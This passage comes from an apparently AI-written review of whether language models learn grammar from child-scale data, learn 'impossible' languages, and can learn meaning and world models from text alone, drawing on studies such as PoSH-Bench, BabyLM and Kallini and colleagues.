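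Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3. The influential sentences shared few words with the test sentences but often shared part of their structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose "themselves" over "itself" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". Both sentences have a reflexive that must match the subject of its verb, though only the second has a relative clause between the two.

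Dai and colleagues also found that, for the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence did less damage than removing indirect evidence. However, the comparison favours indirect evidence because they picked the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. They also used separate sets of test pairs to find the influential sentences and to measure the damage, but both sets came from the same templates, so some of the sentences may support habits that help with these templates rather than the grammatical rule. The damage was greatest where the models were weakest to begin with, which is consistent with this possibility.

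### Four disputed constructions at a child's scale

Most of BLiMP covers grammar that nativists don't consider hard to learn from experience. Yang and colleagues built a test for the disputed cases, PoSH-Bench (PoSH stands for Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis). It covers four constructions with 4,500 minimal pairs:

- Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and not "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
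- Islands: three kinds, including the one in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding: in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to be "herself" because it refers to the girl.
- "Wanna": speakers can shorten "want to" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it. At the three smaller sizes, about three quarters of the words came from transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles. They removed the direct evidence for questions and binding from one version of the text, then checked by hand 1,000 of the remaining questions with two or more auxiliaries and found none that distinguished the linear rule from the hierarchical one. In another version,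 they put the direct evidence back at its natural rate.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50. The training text lacks the direct evidence at 10 and 50 million words but includes it at 100 million.

| | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | 5-gram, 50M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 78.7 |
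| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 74.6 | 43.6 |

Transformers trained on only 10 million words, with no direct evidence, were significantly above chance on all four constructions, as Yang and colleagues emphasise. But with 1,000 test pairs for binding and 1,500 for questions, even very poor scores of 53 and 56 can be significant. On questions, ten times as much text brought no improvement, and the 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformer at every size. The 5-gram model uses only the previous four words, so it can't connect "will" with "leave" across a relative clause. The transformers' scores on questions are therefore no sign that they learned the hierarchical rule.

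Questions are also the clearest test of whether direct evidence helps. At 50 million words, restoring that evidence added roughly 14,000 sentences, and the score rose from 53.8 to 54.1. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments on artificial sentences, 10,000 clear examples were enough to determine which rule the models learned, but those examples made up 9 per cent of the data. The restored sentences made up only 0.2 per cent, and some probably weren't evidence, because Yang and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Forecasters should therefore consider the share of relevant examples as well as their number.

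The test sentences may partly explain the low scores. People rarely say "the man who did read the book", so the grammatical version contains an unusual phrase that the ungrammatical one lacks. But GPT-2, which has the same design as the transformers trained on 50 and 100 million words, scored 79 per cent on the same sentences. The main difference is that GPT-2 was trained on about 8 billion tokens. With enough text, this design can therefore learn much more about questions than it does from a child's amount of text.

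The better results for islands and binding hide large differences:

| | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | 5-gram, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands ("…trust Jack after seeing?") | 73.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| Wh-islands ("What did the girl see whether he likes?") | 93.7 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 75.0 |
| Complex-NP islands ("What did Ruth who helped like the girl?") | 37.4 | 41.6 | 65.4 | 27.2 |
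| Binding, locality | 61.0 | 79.9 | 91.1 | 35.8 |
| Binding, c-command | 44.6 | 50.3 | 55.1 | 50.4 |

The 5-gram model does well on the first two kinds of island, so at least part of the transformers' success there could come from learning which short word sequences are common. For example, "see whether he likes" is an unusual sequence whatever comes before it. On the third kind, where the 5-gram model fails, transformers trained on up to 50 million words score below chance.

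The binding scores look like what a linear rule would produce. A learner that matched the reflexive to the nearest noun before it would get "The boy said the girl likes herself" right, along with the other locality pairs that depend on gender. The c-command pairs test whether the learner has learned that the reflexive can't refer to someone mentioned inside a larger phrase. The nearest noun gives the right answer in some of these pairs but the wrong one in others, such as "The woman said that the man who met the girl likes himself". If the two types are equally common, the nearest-noun rule scores 50 per cent, close to what transformers score at every size. Even GPT-2 reaches only 59 per cent on these pairs, compared with 96 per cent on locality.

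Yang and colleagues couldn't test "wanna" by comparing it directly with "want to", which is so much more common that models would prefer it anyway. Instead, they compared "When do you wanna laugh?" with "Who do you wanna laugh?" These questions are so short that a 5-gram model's window covers almost all of each one, and the model scores between 74 and 80 per cent. GPT-2 scores below chance despite being trained on more text, probably because "wanna" is rare in written text.

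Yang and colleagues also gave the test to GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, which averaged 99 per cent on questions, 95 on islands, nearly 100 on binding and 92 on "wanna". They asked it which sentence was grammatical instead of comparing probabilities, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. Its training data may also have included grammar books and linguistics papers that discuss these constructions. Still, next-token training on enough text, followed by post-training, evidently produces a model that can make these distinctions.

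### Would a better bias close the gap?

If transformers lack a bias that children have, adding it should help. Yang and colleagues tried adding three biases to models trained on 10 million words. One group of models first learned to predict sequences of nested brackets, which might prepare them for nested phrases. In a second group, training pushed the attention between words to follow their distance in a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The third group began with attention mostly limited to nearby words and gradually gained access to more distant ones, to imitate a child's growing memory.

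The second method gave the best results on BLiMP and other broad tests of grammar. On PoSH-Bench, all three methods made much less difference. The grammatical analysis helped somewhat with questions and binding, and brackets combined with limited memory helped with islands. No method helped consistently with all four constructions, which counts somewhat against nativists who think the models just need a single preference for hierarchical structure. But the models were small, and Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each bias, so other versions might do better.

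They also compared their models with children in earlier studies:

| | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 38% (age 3–4) | 80% (4–5) | 54% |
| Adjunct islands | 67% (3) | 78% (4) | 91% |
| Complex-NP islands | 55% (3–4) | 93% (4–5) | 42% |
| Binding | 58% (4) | 89% (6) | 65% |

The children had to produce sentences, interpret them or act them out, while the models only had to choose between two sentences. This makes the gap on questions larger than it looks, because a model can score 50 per cent by guessing and a child who has to produce a whole question can't. The model appears to be ahead on adjunct islands, though the different tasks make that hard to interpret. Children's scores rise steeply within a year or two on questions, complex-NP islands and binding. When their training text grows from 10 to 100 million words, transformers also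 improve by 28 points on complex-NP islands and 20 on binding, but they don't improve on questions.

### The BabyLM challenge

PoSH-Bench tested a few fairly standard models. Since 2023, researchers have also competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best model on at most 10 or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the first three rounds and related studies. The best entry scored 81 per cent on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and the majority answer of a group is right 96 per cent of the time.

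These scores are impressive for so little text, but the training is less like a child's experience than the word limits suggest. The winning model was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks using the words on either side. Only about 10 per cent of its training text was speech to children. The first two rounds allowed any number of passes through the text, and the limit is now ten, so a model can process up to a billion words. Models trained only to predict the next token score lower. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives 74.7 per cent for the 2026 challenge's standard GPT-2 model with 100 million words, and 78.2 per cent for a version that also learns how to divide words into pieces.

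Bazin and colleagues point out that models learn most of what they will learn about grammar from the first 10 million words. If models do badly on a construction at that point, they often don't improve much with 100 million. They also point out that speech to children, the natural material for learning a language, gives models no consistent advantage. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of it got the same BLiMP score as models trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues think this suggests that models and children learn differently. The evidence so far comes mostly from English, but Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese.

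### The premise that gives way

In the filtering experiments, models with no built-in grammar do nearly as well on many constructions without direct examples as with them, because ordinary sentences that share part of the structure are evidence too. This makes it unsafe to infer, as nativists often did, that the evidence doesn't favor one rule over another because direct examples are scarce. Anyone arguing that a rule can't be learned from speech now has to consider the rest of the language too.

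That doesn't refute the argument for the cases nativists care about most. No model trained on a child's amount of ordinary text has clearly learned the question rule, complex-NP islands or parasitic gaps. Bazin and colleagues are right that the models don't prove that syntax is learnable without linguistic biases. But the models don't prove that such biases are necessary either. GPT-2 has the same design as the largest child-scale model and does far better on questions after training on about 80 times as much text. How children manage with so little is still unexplained. An inborn preference for certain grammars could be the reason, but so could the meanings, situations and conversations that are missing from the text.

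This gap hardly matters for large models in ordinary grammar, because they train on enough text to close it. It could reappear for anything as rare in trillions of words as complex questions are in a child's 50 million. The child-scale results suggest that in such cases a model may learn a shortcut, like making the verb agree with the nearest noun, and keep using it even after training on much more data.

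## Do language models learn languages that people could not?

Language models trained on only as many words as a child encounters fail to learn some of the grammar that every child learns. Nativists object that they also learn too much. In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that such programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

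The accusation matters because human languages resemble one another in many ways, which nativists attribute to biases that all children share. A learner that acquired every language equally easily would have no such biases, so it couldn't explain why some kinds of language never occur. Such a model would be "uninformative about the cognitive structures children use to acquire language", according to *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025). Steven Pinker and Alan Prince raised the same objection in 1988 to a network that learned English past tenses. They argued that it could have learned equally well to form them by reversing the word.

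The question also matters to forecasters, because if a learner has no preferences and its data fit two rules equally well, there is no basis for predicting which rule it will learn.

### What counts as impossible

In this debate, an impossible language is one that breaks a restriction that nativists think the human capacity for language imposes. The usual examples have rules that count words, such as "put the negation after the third word". A language can also be missing from the world for other reasons, such as historical accident or being a poor way to communicate. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, mention a version of English in which speakers repeat every sentence four times. The fact that nobody speaks it is not evidence about how children learn.

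Linguists have not agreed on which languages people could not learn, and there is little evidence from human experiments. As Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, exposing children only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical, so the experiments use adults. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, and to a group of other adults. Everyone mastered the natural rules. The other adults, but not Christopher, eventually mastered unnatural rules that respected the structure of the sentence, such as reversing subject and verb to express negation. Nobody mastered a rule that expressed emphasis by marking the third word. Smith and colleagues thought that Christopher had only his gift for language to rely on, while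 the others could also treat some of the rules as puzzles.

Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real rules with invented ones. One invented rule formed questions by reversing the word order of the statement. The learners mastered both kinds of rule but responded faster on the real ones. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, rose as they learned the real rules, but better performance on the invented rules was associated with lower activity there.

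Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, stress that Musso's volunteers learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. "Impossible" can therefore mean at most that people don't learn such rules the way they learn a language. This weakens the objection to language models, since adults can also pass the accuracy test that is supposed to set the models apart.

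### One sentence, seven alterations

Researchers make impossible languages by applying a fixed recipe to every sentence of an ordinary text. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, devised most of the recipes now in use. The table applies them to one sentence, with whole words as the units for simplicity. (The models work on tokens.)

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| None | She cleans his very messy old desk |
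| Full reversal | desk old messy very his cleans She |
| Partial reversal, after a marker R at a random point | She cleans his R desk old messy very |
| Local shuffle, in windows of three words | his She cleans old very messy desk |
| Even-odd shuffle, taking every second word first | She his messy desk cleans very old |
| Deterministic shuffle, with one fixed order for all seven-word sentences | messy cleans desk She old his very |
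| Random shuffle, with a new order for every sentence | very She desk his old cleans messy |
| Hop, with the verb's ending four words late | She clean his very messy old S desk |

In the last row, S stands for the singular ending of "cleans". In the comparison text for this alteration, the same marker comes directly after the verb, as in "She clean S his very messy old desk". Someone who knows the procedure can undo every alteration except the random shuffle.

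### From agreement to learning curves

The article by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull cited a single experiment. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of altered Wikipedia text and tested whether they chose the right form of the verb, such as "barks" after "The dog". Each alteration began at a random point in the sentence and either reversed the remaining words, inserted the same word 23 times, or replaced each remaining word with a fixed but arbitrary substitute. The networks were right 79.3 per cent of the time on both ordinary English and the partly reversed text, 75.6 per cent with the substitutes, and 73.2 per cent with the repeated word. None of the differences was statistically significant.

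The experiment was a weak test of whether the networks learned these languages equally easily. Mitchell and Bowers report averages over four runs, and the average for the repeated word has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of six points. They also tested the networks only after forty passes through the text, by which time a network that learned more slowly could have caught up.

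Kallini and colleagues instead measured perplexity throughout training. They trained GPT-2 models on the BabyLM text, with five runs for each language. Ordinary English had lower perplexity than every shuffled version at every stage. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the deterministic shuffles and then the local shuffles, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Reversed English was much closer to its control in perplexity, and the hop languages were almost indistinguishable from theirs.

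Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so it can hide difficulty with a single marker. Kallini and colleagues looked at the verb markers alone and found that the models predicted them best directly after the verb, less well four tokens later and worst four words later. The models still learned the counting rules. The researchers also replaced a model's internal representation of a singular subject with that of a plural one and checked whether the predicted marker changed. All the hop models tracked the subject in the same way, though the model trained on the natural rule learned to do so sooner.

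### Nine languages

Ziv and colleagues tried the method on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and used six alterations. Four were versions of a deterministic shuffle, a local shuffle and the two reversals. The fifth moved a verb marker three tokens along, and the sixth swapped the first and third tokens of every sentence.

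Across 54 comparisons between a real language and an altered one, the real language was easier in 28, about what chance would produce (p = 0.89).

| Alteration | Real language easier |
|---|---|
| Local shuffle | 8 of 9 |
| Full reversal | 2 of 9 |
| First and third tokens swapped | 2 of 9 |
| The other three together | 16 of 27 |

Many of the paired learning curves were nearly identical, so trivial differences could determine which one was lower. Counting only which curve was lower also gives a tiny gap the same weight as a large one. The result therefore refutes the claim that GPT-2 reliably learns real languages more easily, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has no learning biases.

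Ziv and colleagues also found that perplexity did not separate the nine real languages from all the altered ones. Russian, Italian and all their altered versions had higher perplexities than every version of the other seven languages. This comparison is less informative, because perplexity also depends on how predictable the text is and how well the list of tokens suits the language.

Some of the disagreement with Kallini and colleagues may come from technical choices. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces instead of using a tokenizer fitted to each language, and they did not start training with a gradually rising learning rate. They accept that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argue that learning curves would then be too fragile to explain which languages exist.

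### Nearby words

Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's preference was related to information locality, the tendency for parts of a text that help predict each other to be close together. In English, "very" comes right before "messy", but a shuffle can put them far apart. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) adopted this explanation in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. People are thought to favour locality too, because they process speech as it arrives and can hold only a limited amount in memory.

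The best test so far comes from Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*. They measured how uncertain the next word is for a reader who sees only the last few words. For a window of $m$ words, counting the one to be predicted, this is

$$H_m = -\sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{y} P(y \mid c)\,\log P(y \mid c)$$

where $c$ runs over all sequences of $m-1$ words and $y$ over the words that can follow. Someya and colleagues used only alterations that can be undone. Since each altered sentence then corresponds to exactly one English sentence, the text as a whole is no less predictable than before, and an ideal predictor would do equally well on all versions. Any gap in loss must come from the learner.

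| Version of the text | Uncertainty given the last three words |
|---|---|
| English | 2.92 |
| Full reversal | 2.98 |
| Local shuffle, windows of three | 3.68 |
| Even-odd shuffle | 3.76 |
| Local shuffle, windows of seven | 4.03 |
| Deterministic shuffle | 4.60 |

Someya and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on 124 versions of an English newspaper corpus. A single measure of each version accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in loss for both kinds of network. The same trend appeared in 225 artificial languages that they generated with random automata, so it isn't peculiar to English. They acknowledge that the evidence is still a correlation.

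Locality can explain most of the conflicting results. Reversing a sentence leaves its neighbours next to each other, so reversed text should be nearly as easy to learn as English. Swapping two tokens or moving one marker hardly disturbs the rest of the sentence. Ziv and colleagues and Kallini and colleagues found that these alterations made little difference. Two results don't fit this explanation, though. Ziv and colleagues got their clearest separation from the local shuffle, so the global shuffle, which damages locality far more, can't have been harder in all nine languages. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found reversed English much harder for GPT-2, with up to 2.25 times the loss, but they ran each condition only once.

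Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reject this line of argument. They argue that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are just more complex or random. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a deterministic shuffle amounts to a separate random language for each sentence length, so any learner would find it harder than a single language. They also argue that the impossible languages models learn easily are enough to refute the models as accounts of human learning.

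They are right about the random shuffle, because it makes the text itself less predictable. The point about complexity is less convincing. A list that gives a fixed order for every sentence length up to 50 tokens takes only about 4,600 bits. The ideal learner that Chater and Vitányi describe would incur at most about that much extra prediction loss in total, which is negligible in a text of millions of words. Text shuffled this way is hard to predict because of the computation required. To predict the next word, a model has to consider what the words it hasn't seen yet might be, including those that come earlier in the English sentence. Networks that do this badly have a bias, though not one specific to language.

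Futrell and Mahowald reply that Kallini and colleagues found every impossible version harder to learn than English, not just two. That is accurate, but for several versions the difference was tiny. The two sides disagree more about what the models are for. Bowers and Mitchell want a model that fails where people fail, while Futrell and Mahowald want to know which general preferences help with language, even if those preferences don't exclude everything else.

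The models easily learn languages altered by reversal and counting, which complicates the original accusation. These alterations are the standard examples of what human grammar excludes, yet a preference for locality barely penalizes either. GPT-2 does have a preference that suits human languages, but it doesn't separate possible languages from impossible ones in the same place linguists do.

### Does the preference fade with size?

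All these experiments used small networks. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which have up to 14 billion parameters. The paper reports how much higher a model's perplexity is on altered text than on ordinary English.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, English | Gap, deterministic shuffle | Gap, random shuffle |
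|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 23.2 | 58.3% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 4.6 | 39.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4.4 | 36.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 2.7 | 21.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 2.5 | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 2.5 | 17.0% | 39.3% |

The gap for the deterministic shuffle falls from 58 per cent at the top of the table to 17 per cent at the bottom, and the gap for partly reversed text falls from 10 per cent to 3. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammatical structure and more on meaning, and can therefore master impossible languages.

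But the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on altered versions of about 10 million words. A model that has already learned English only has to learn how the deterministic shuffle reorders the words, not what they mean or which of them go together. In this respect it is more like Musso's adult volunteers than like a child. So the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of earlier training, or show what a large network would learn easily from scratch.

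The figures within each family are also evidence against size as the main cause. Qwen's gap doesn't shrink between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the drop at 14 billion is based on one model. The smallest Qwen has a much smaller gap than a Llama six times its size. These families differ in their training text, tokenizers and much else.

The Qwen models' perplexities on randomly shuffled text, 3.4 to 3.6, are also oddly low. Ten different words can be arranged in 3.6 million orders. If all are equally likely, even a model given the ten words in advance would have a perplexity of at least $(10!)^{1/10}$, or about 4.5. For seven words the minimum is 3.4. The Qwen figures therefore leave almost no room for uncertainty about which words appear. Perhaps most of the sentences were very short, or perhaps the average includes tokens that are trivial to predict, such as the padding that brings sentences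 to equal length. Padding would shrink every gap in the Qwen rows, and part of the fall from 37 to 17 per cent would then have nothing to do with learning.

The random shuffle doesn't fit the proposed explanation either. If larger models relied less on word order, losing it should hurt them less, but the gap grows with model size in both families. Jia and colleagues also classified an altered language as keeping all its meaning whenever the alteration can be undone, so their classification reflects reversibility rather than a measurement of how much meaning a text keeps.

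To find out whether network size weakens the preference for locality, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes from scratch on the same altered and unaltered texts. Until someone does, the safest reading is that extensive training on ordinary text makes scrambled versions of that text easier to learn.

### Learning a rule and choosing it

GPT-2's gap of 58 per cent on the deterministic shuffle is a large handicap, equal to about two-thirds of a bit per token. In the same study, the gap on fully reversed text is 1 per cent. The preference for locality is therefore strong when an alteration scatters related words and almost absent when it doesn't. The commentary *A promise of LLMs* argues that language models prefer natural languages less strongly than people do.

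The preference probably comes from predicting text one token at a time, as Kallini and colleagues suggest, and not from a limited memory like a person's, because a transformer can access a distant word as easily as a recent one. Kallini and Potts propose restricting this access to see whether the models' preferences become more like people's.

A network can be biased toward one rule over another even when the gap in perplexity between them is small. Suppose its bias against a counting rule amounts to 1,000 bits. In a text of 100 million words that all follow the counting rule, that bias would add only 0.00001 bits per word, far too little to see on a learning curve. But if the text fitted a counting rule and a hierarchical rule equally well, the same bias would determine which one the network learned. Impossible-language experiments show what a network can learn when its data fit only one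 rule. To find out which rule it learns when more than one fits, researchers need ambiguous training sets like those for English questions.

These results still mean that we can't predict a language model will miss a regularity just because no person would pick it up. Even a model as small as GPT-2 can learn, for example, that a marker always comes four words after the verb, if the training text follows that rule consistently.

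## Can text alone teach meaning and a model of the world?

A learner can tell which sentences are grammatical without knowing what any of them mean. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it has. Like the poverty of the stimulus argument about grammar, their argument starts from evidence that fits too many possibilities. Nativists infer an inborn bias because they know that children succeed in learning grammar, whereas Bender and Koller infer that the model will fail to learn meaning.

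### The octopus on the cable

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send back something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

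Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment sees only the expressions. This evidence fits the correct pairing of words with things, but it also fits any other pairing that leaves the relations between the words unchanged. More messages would not help, because they would be more evidence of the same kind.

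Bender and Koller make the same point with two variations. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and separately on unlabelled photos, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, but use them to draw attention to what is missing from the training data.

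The argument combines two claims. The first is that the octopus can't connect "coconut" with coconuts, which follows almost directly from the definition of meaning. The second is a prediction that its replies will eventually differ from those of someone who knows what the words refer to. Forecasters care mainly about the second, and its truth depends on how much information about the world text contains.

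Children don't learn from words alone either. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German. In another study, toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was looking at the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Children can still learn a lot when one sense is missing. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a young blind girl who used "look" for exploring things with her hands, yet understood that sighted people look with their eyes and from a distance. But she could touch things and talk to people who shared her surroundings, so her case doesn't show what text alone can teach.

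### What speakers give away

People mostly try to write things that are true and worth saying, so their text contains evidence about meaning. Programmers leave similar evidence when they write tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by one that asserts that x equals 3. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use such tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether an ideal learner could learn meaning from assertions alone. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. If each expression keeps the same value in every context, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed by going through a fixed list of all possible strings and representing each expression by the first string with the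 same value. Two expressions then have the same representative exactly when they mean the same thing.

If values can change with context, the learner may fail. The proof uses a family of programming languages, each with its own number $M$, which is unknown to the learner and may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number $n$ is less than $M$. Suppose $M$ is infinite and the learner has tried many programs, the largest with $n = 1{,}000$. Every answer was "true", but every answer would also have been "true" if $M$ were 1,001. However many programs the learner tries, some finite $M$ would give the same answers.

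This proof works much like Gold's and has a similar weakness. The learner must be right for every $n$, so one that is right up to a million and wrong beyond that counts as a failure. If $n is limited, the task is easy, because about twenty well-chosen questions can locate $M$ among a million possibilities. Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, but experiments do support their distinction. According to *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), networks trained only on expressions from a logical language learned to evaluate them when values were independent of context, and did substantially worse when values depended on context.

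A more encouraging result comes from Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. Suppose speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. If $p(xy)$ is the probability that someone says $x$ and then $y$,

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx)$$

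"John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat". Everyone who says the first sentence also believes the second, so they are as likely to say the second next as to repeat the first. People who say "John has a cat" are less likely to say "John has at least two cats" next than to repeat themselves, because some of them believe he has only one.

Real speakers prefer to be informative and brief. If they weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it, the test becomes

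$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$, and the right side compares repeating $y$ with stopping after $y$. When $x$ entails $y$, saying $y$ after $x$ is as pointless as saying $y$ twice. A model that predicted such speakers perfectly would have to reflect entailment in its probabilities. It couldn't get there by counting, however. Estimating the probabilities from frequencies would take about $10^{10}$ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word ones.

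Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The models' probabilities distinguished entailing sentence pairs from others better than chance, and on the general data sets, models that predicted text better usually distinguished them better. But the theory predicts that sentences entailed by the preceding text will be less likely than others, and the models mostly gave them higher probabilities.

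People are often redundant, and the theory wrongly assumed that they avoid it. In six collections of text, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed from the few sentences before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence about once in 100,000. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people often spell out what they have already implied when they explain something. Text therefore contains evidence about entailment, and models learn some of it, but a forecaster who trusted the theory would have expected the opposite pattern.

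None of this refutes Bender and Koller's first claim. Entailment relates sentences to each other, and a model could learn every entailment among sentences about coconuts without being able to find a coconut in a photograph. Developers can connect words to objects by training the model on images as well, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach some aspects of meaning.

### Which distinctions prediction requires

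How much of the world a model needs to represent in order to predict text has a precise answer in the ideal case. An optimal predictor must keep two histories apart exactly when they imply different futures. For two histories $h$ and $h'$ (two texts so far),

$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h') \text{ for every possible future}$$

Each group of equivalent histories is a predictive state. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what prediction requires. The theory implies that prediction involves abstraction, because histories in the same group may have few words in common.

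The principle gives a mixed answer for the octopus. If A's roof leaks, later messages will probably mention it, so an octopus that predicts well has to keep track of the roof. If no message describes or depends on what a coconut looks like, the octopus has no reason to represent the coconut's appearance.

A small example shows how the states work. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point should consider the three positions equally likely. Suppose the first digit is 0. It was either the fixed 0, with probability 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 0, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first is twice as likely, so the reader should believe with probability 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next.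 Repeating this calculation for longer histories gives:

| Digits seen | What comes next in the cycle | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | The fixed 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 110 | The fixed 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | The random digit | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The histories "00" and "110" belong to the same state. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but these two histories belong to different states because the odds for the digit after that are different.

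Next-token training scores only the next digit at each step, so it isn't obvious that a network will distinguish "01" from "10". Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer doesn't have to summarise the past, because it can look up earlier tokens at every step. Even perfect next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that its final layer represents predictive states, so experiments have to settle whether transformers form them.

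Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes whose hidden states they knew. They calculated the ideal beliefs for every sequence, which are the probabilities of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and used linear regression to look for them in the network's activations. One process had three hidden states, so its ideal beliefs can be plotted as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. The regression recovered the same fractal from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. The fractal appeared gradually during training and held up on sequences they had not used to fit the regression. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

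Another process produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. It had 36 ideal belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token, but the network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). These distinctions were spread over several layers, and the final layer alone did not preserve them.

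This is good evidence for the principle in tiny worlds. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers have to search for shapes that look like beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a search in large pretrained models. Only one group of features passed both the test based on prediction and the test based on changing the activations.

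### Good predictions from a bad map

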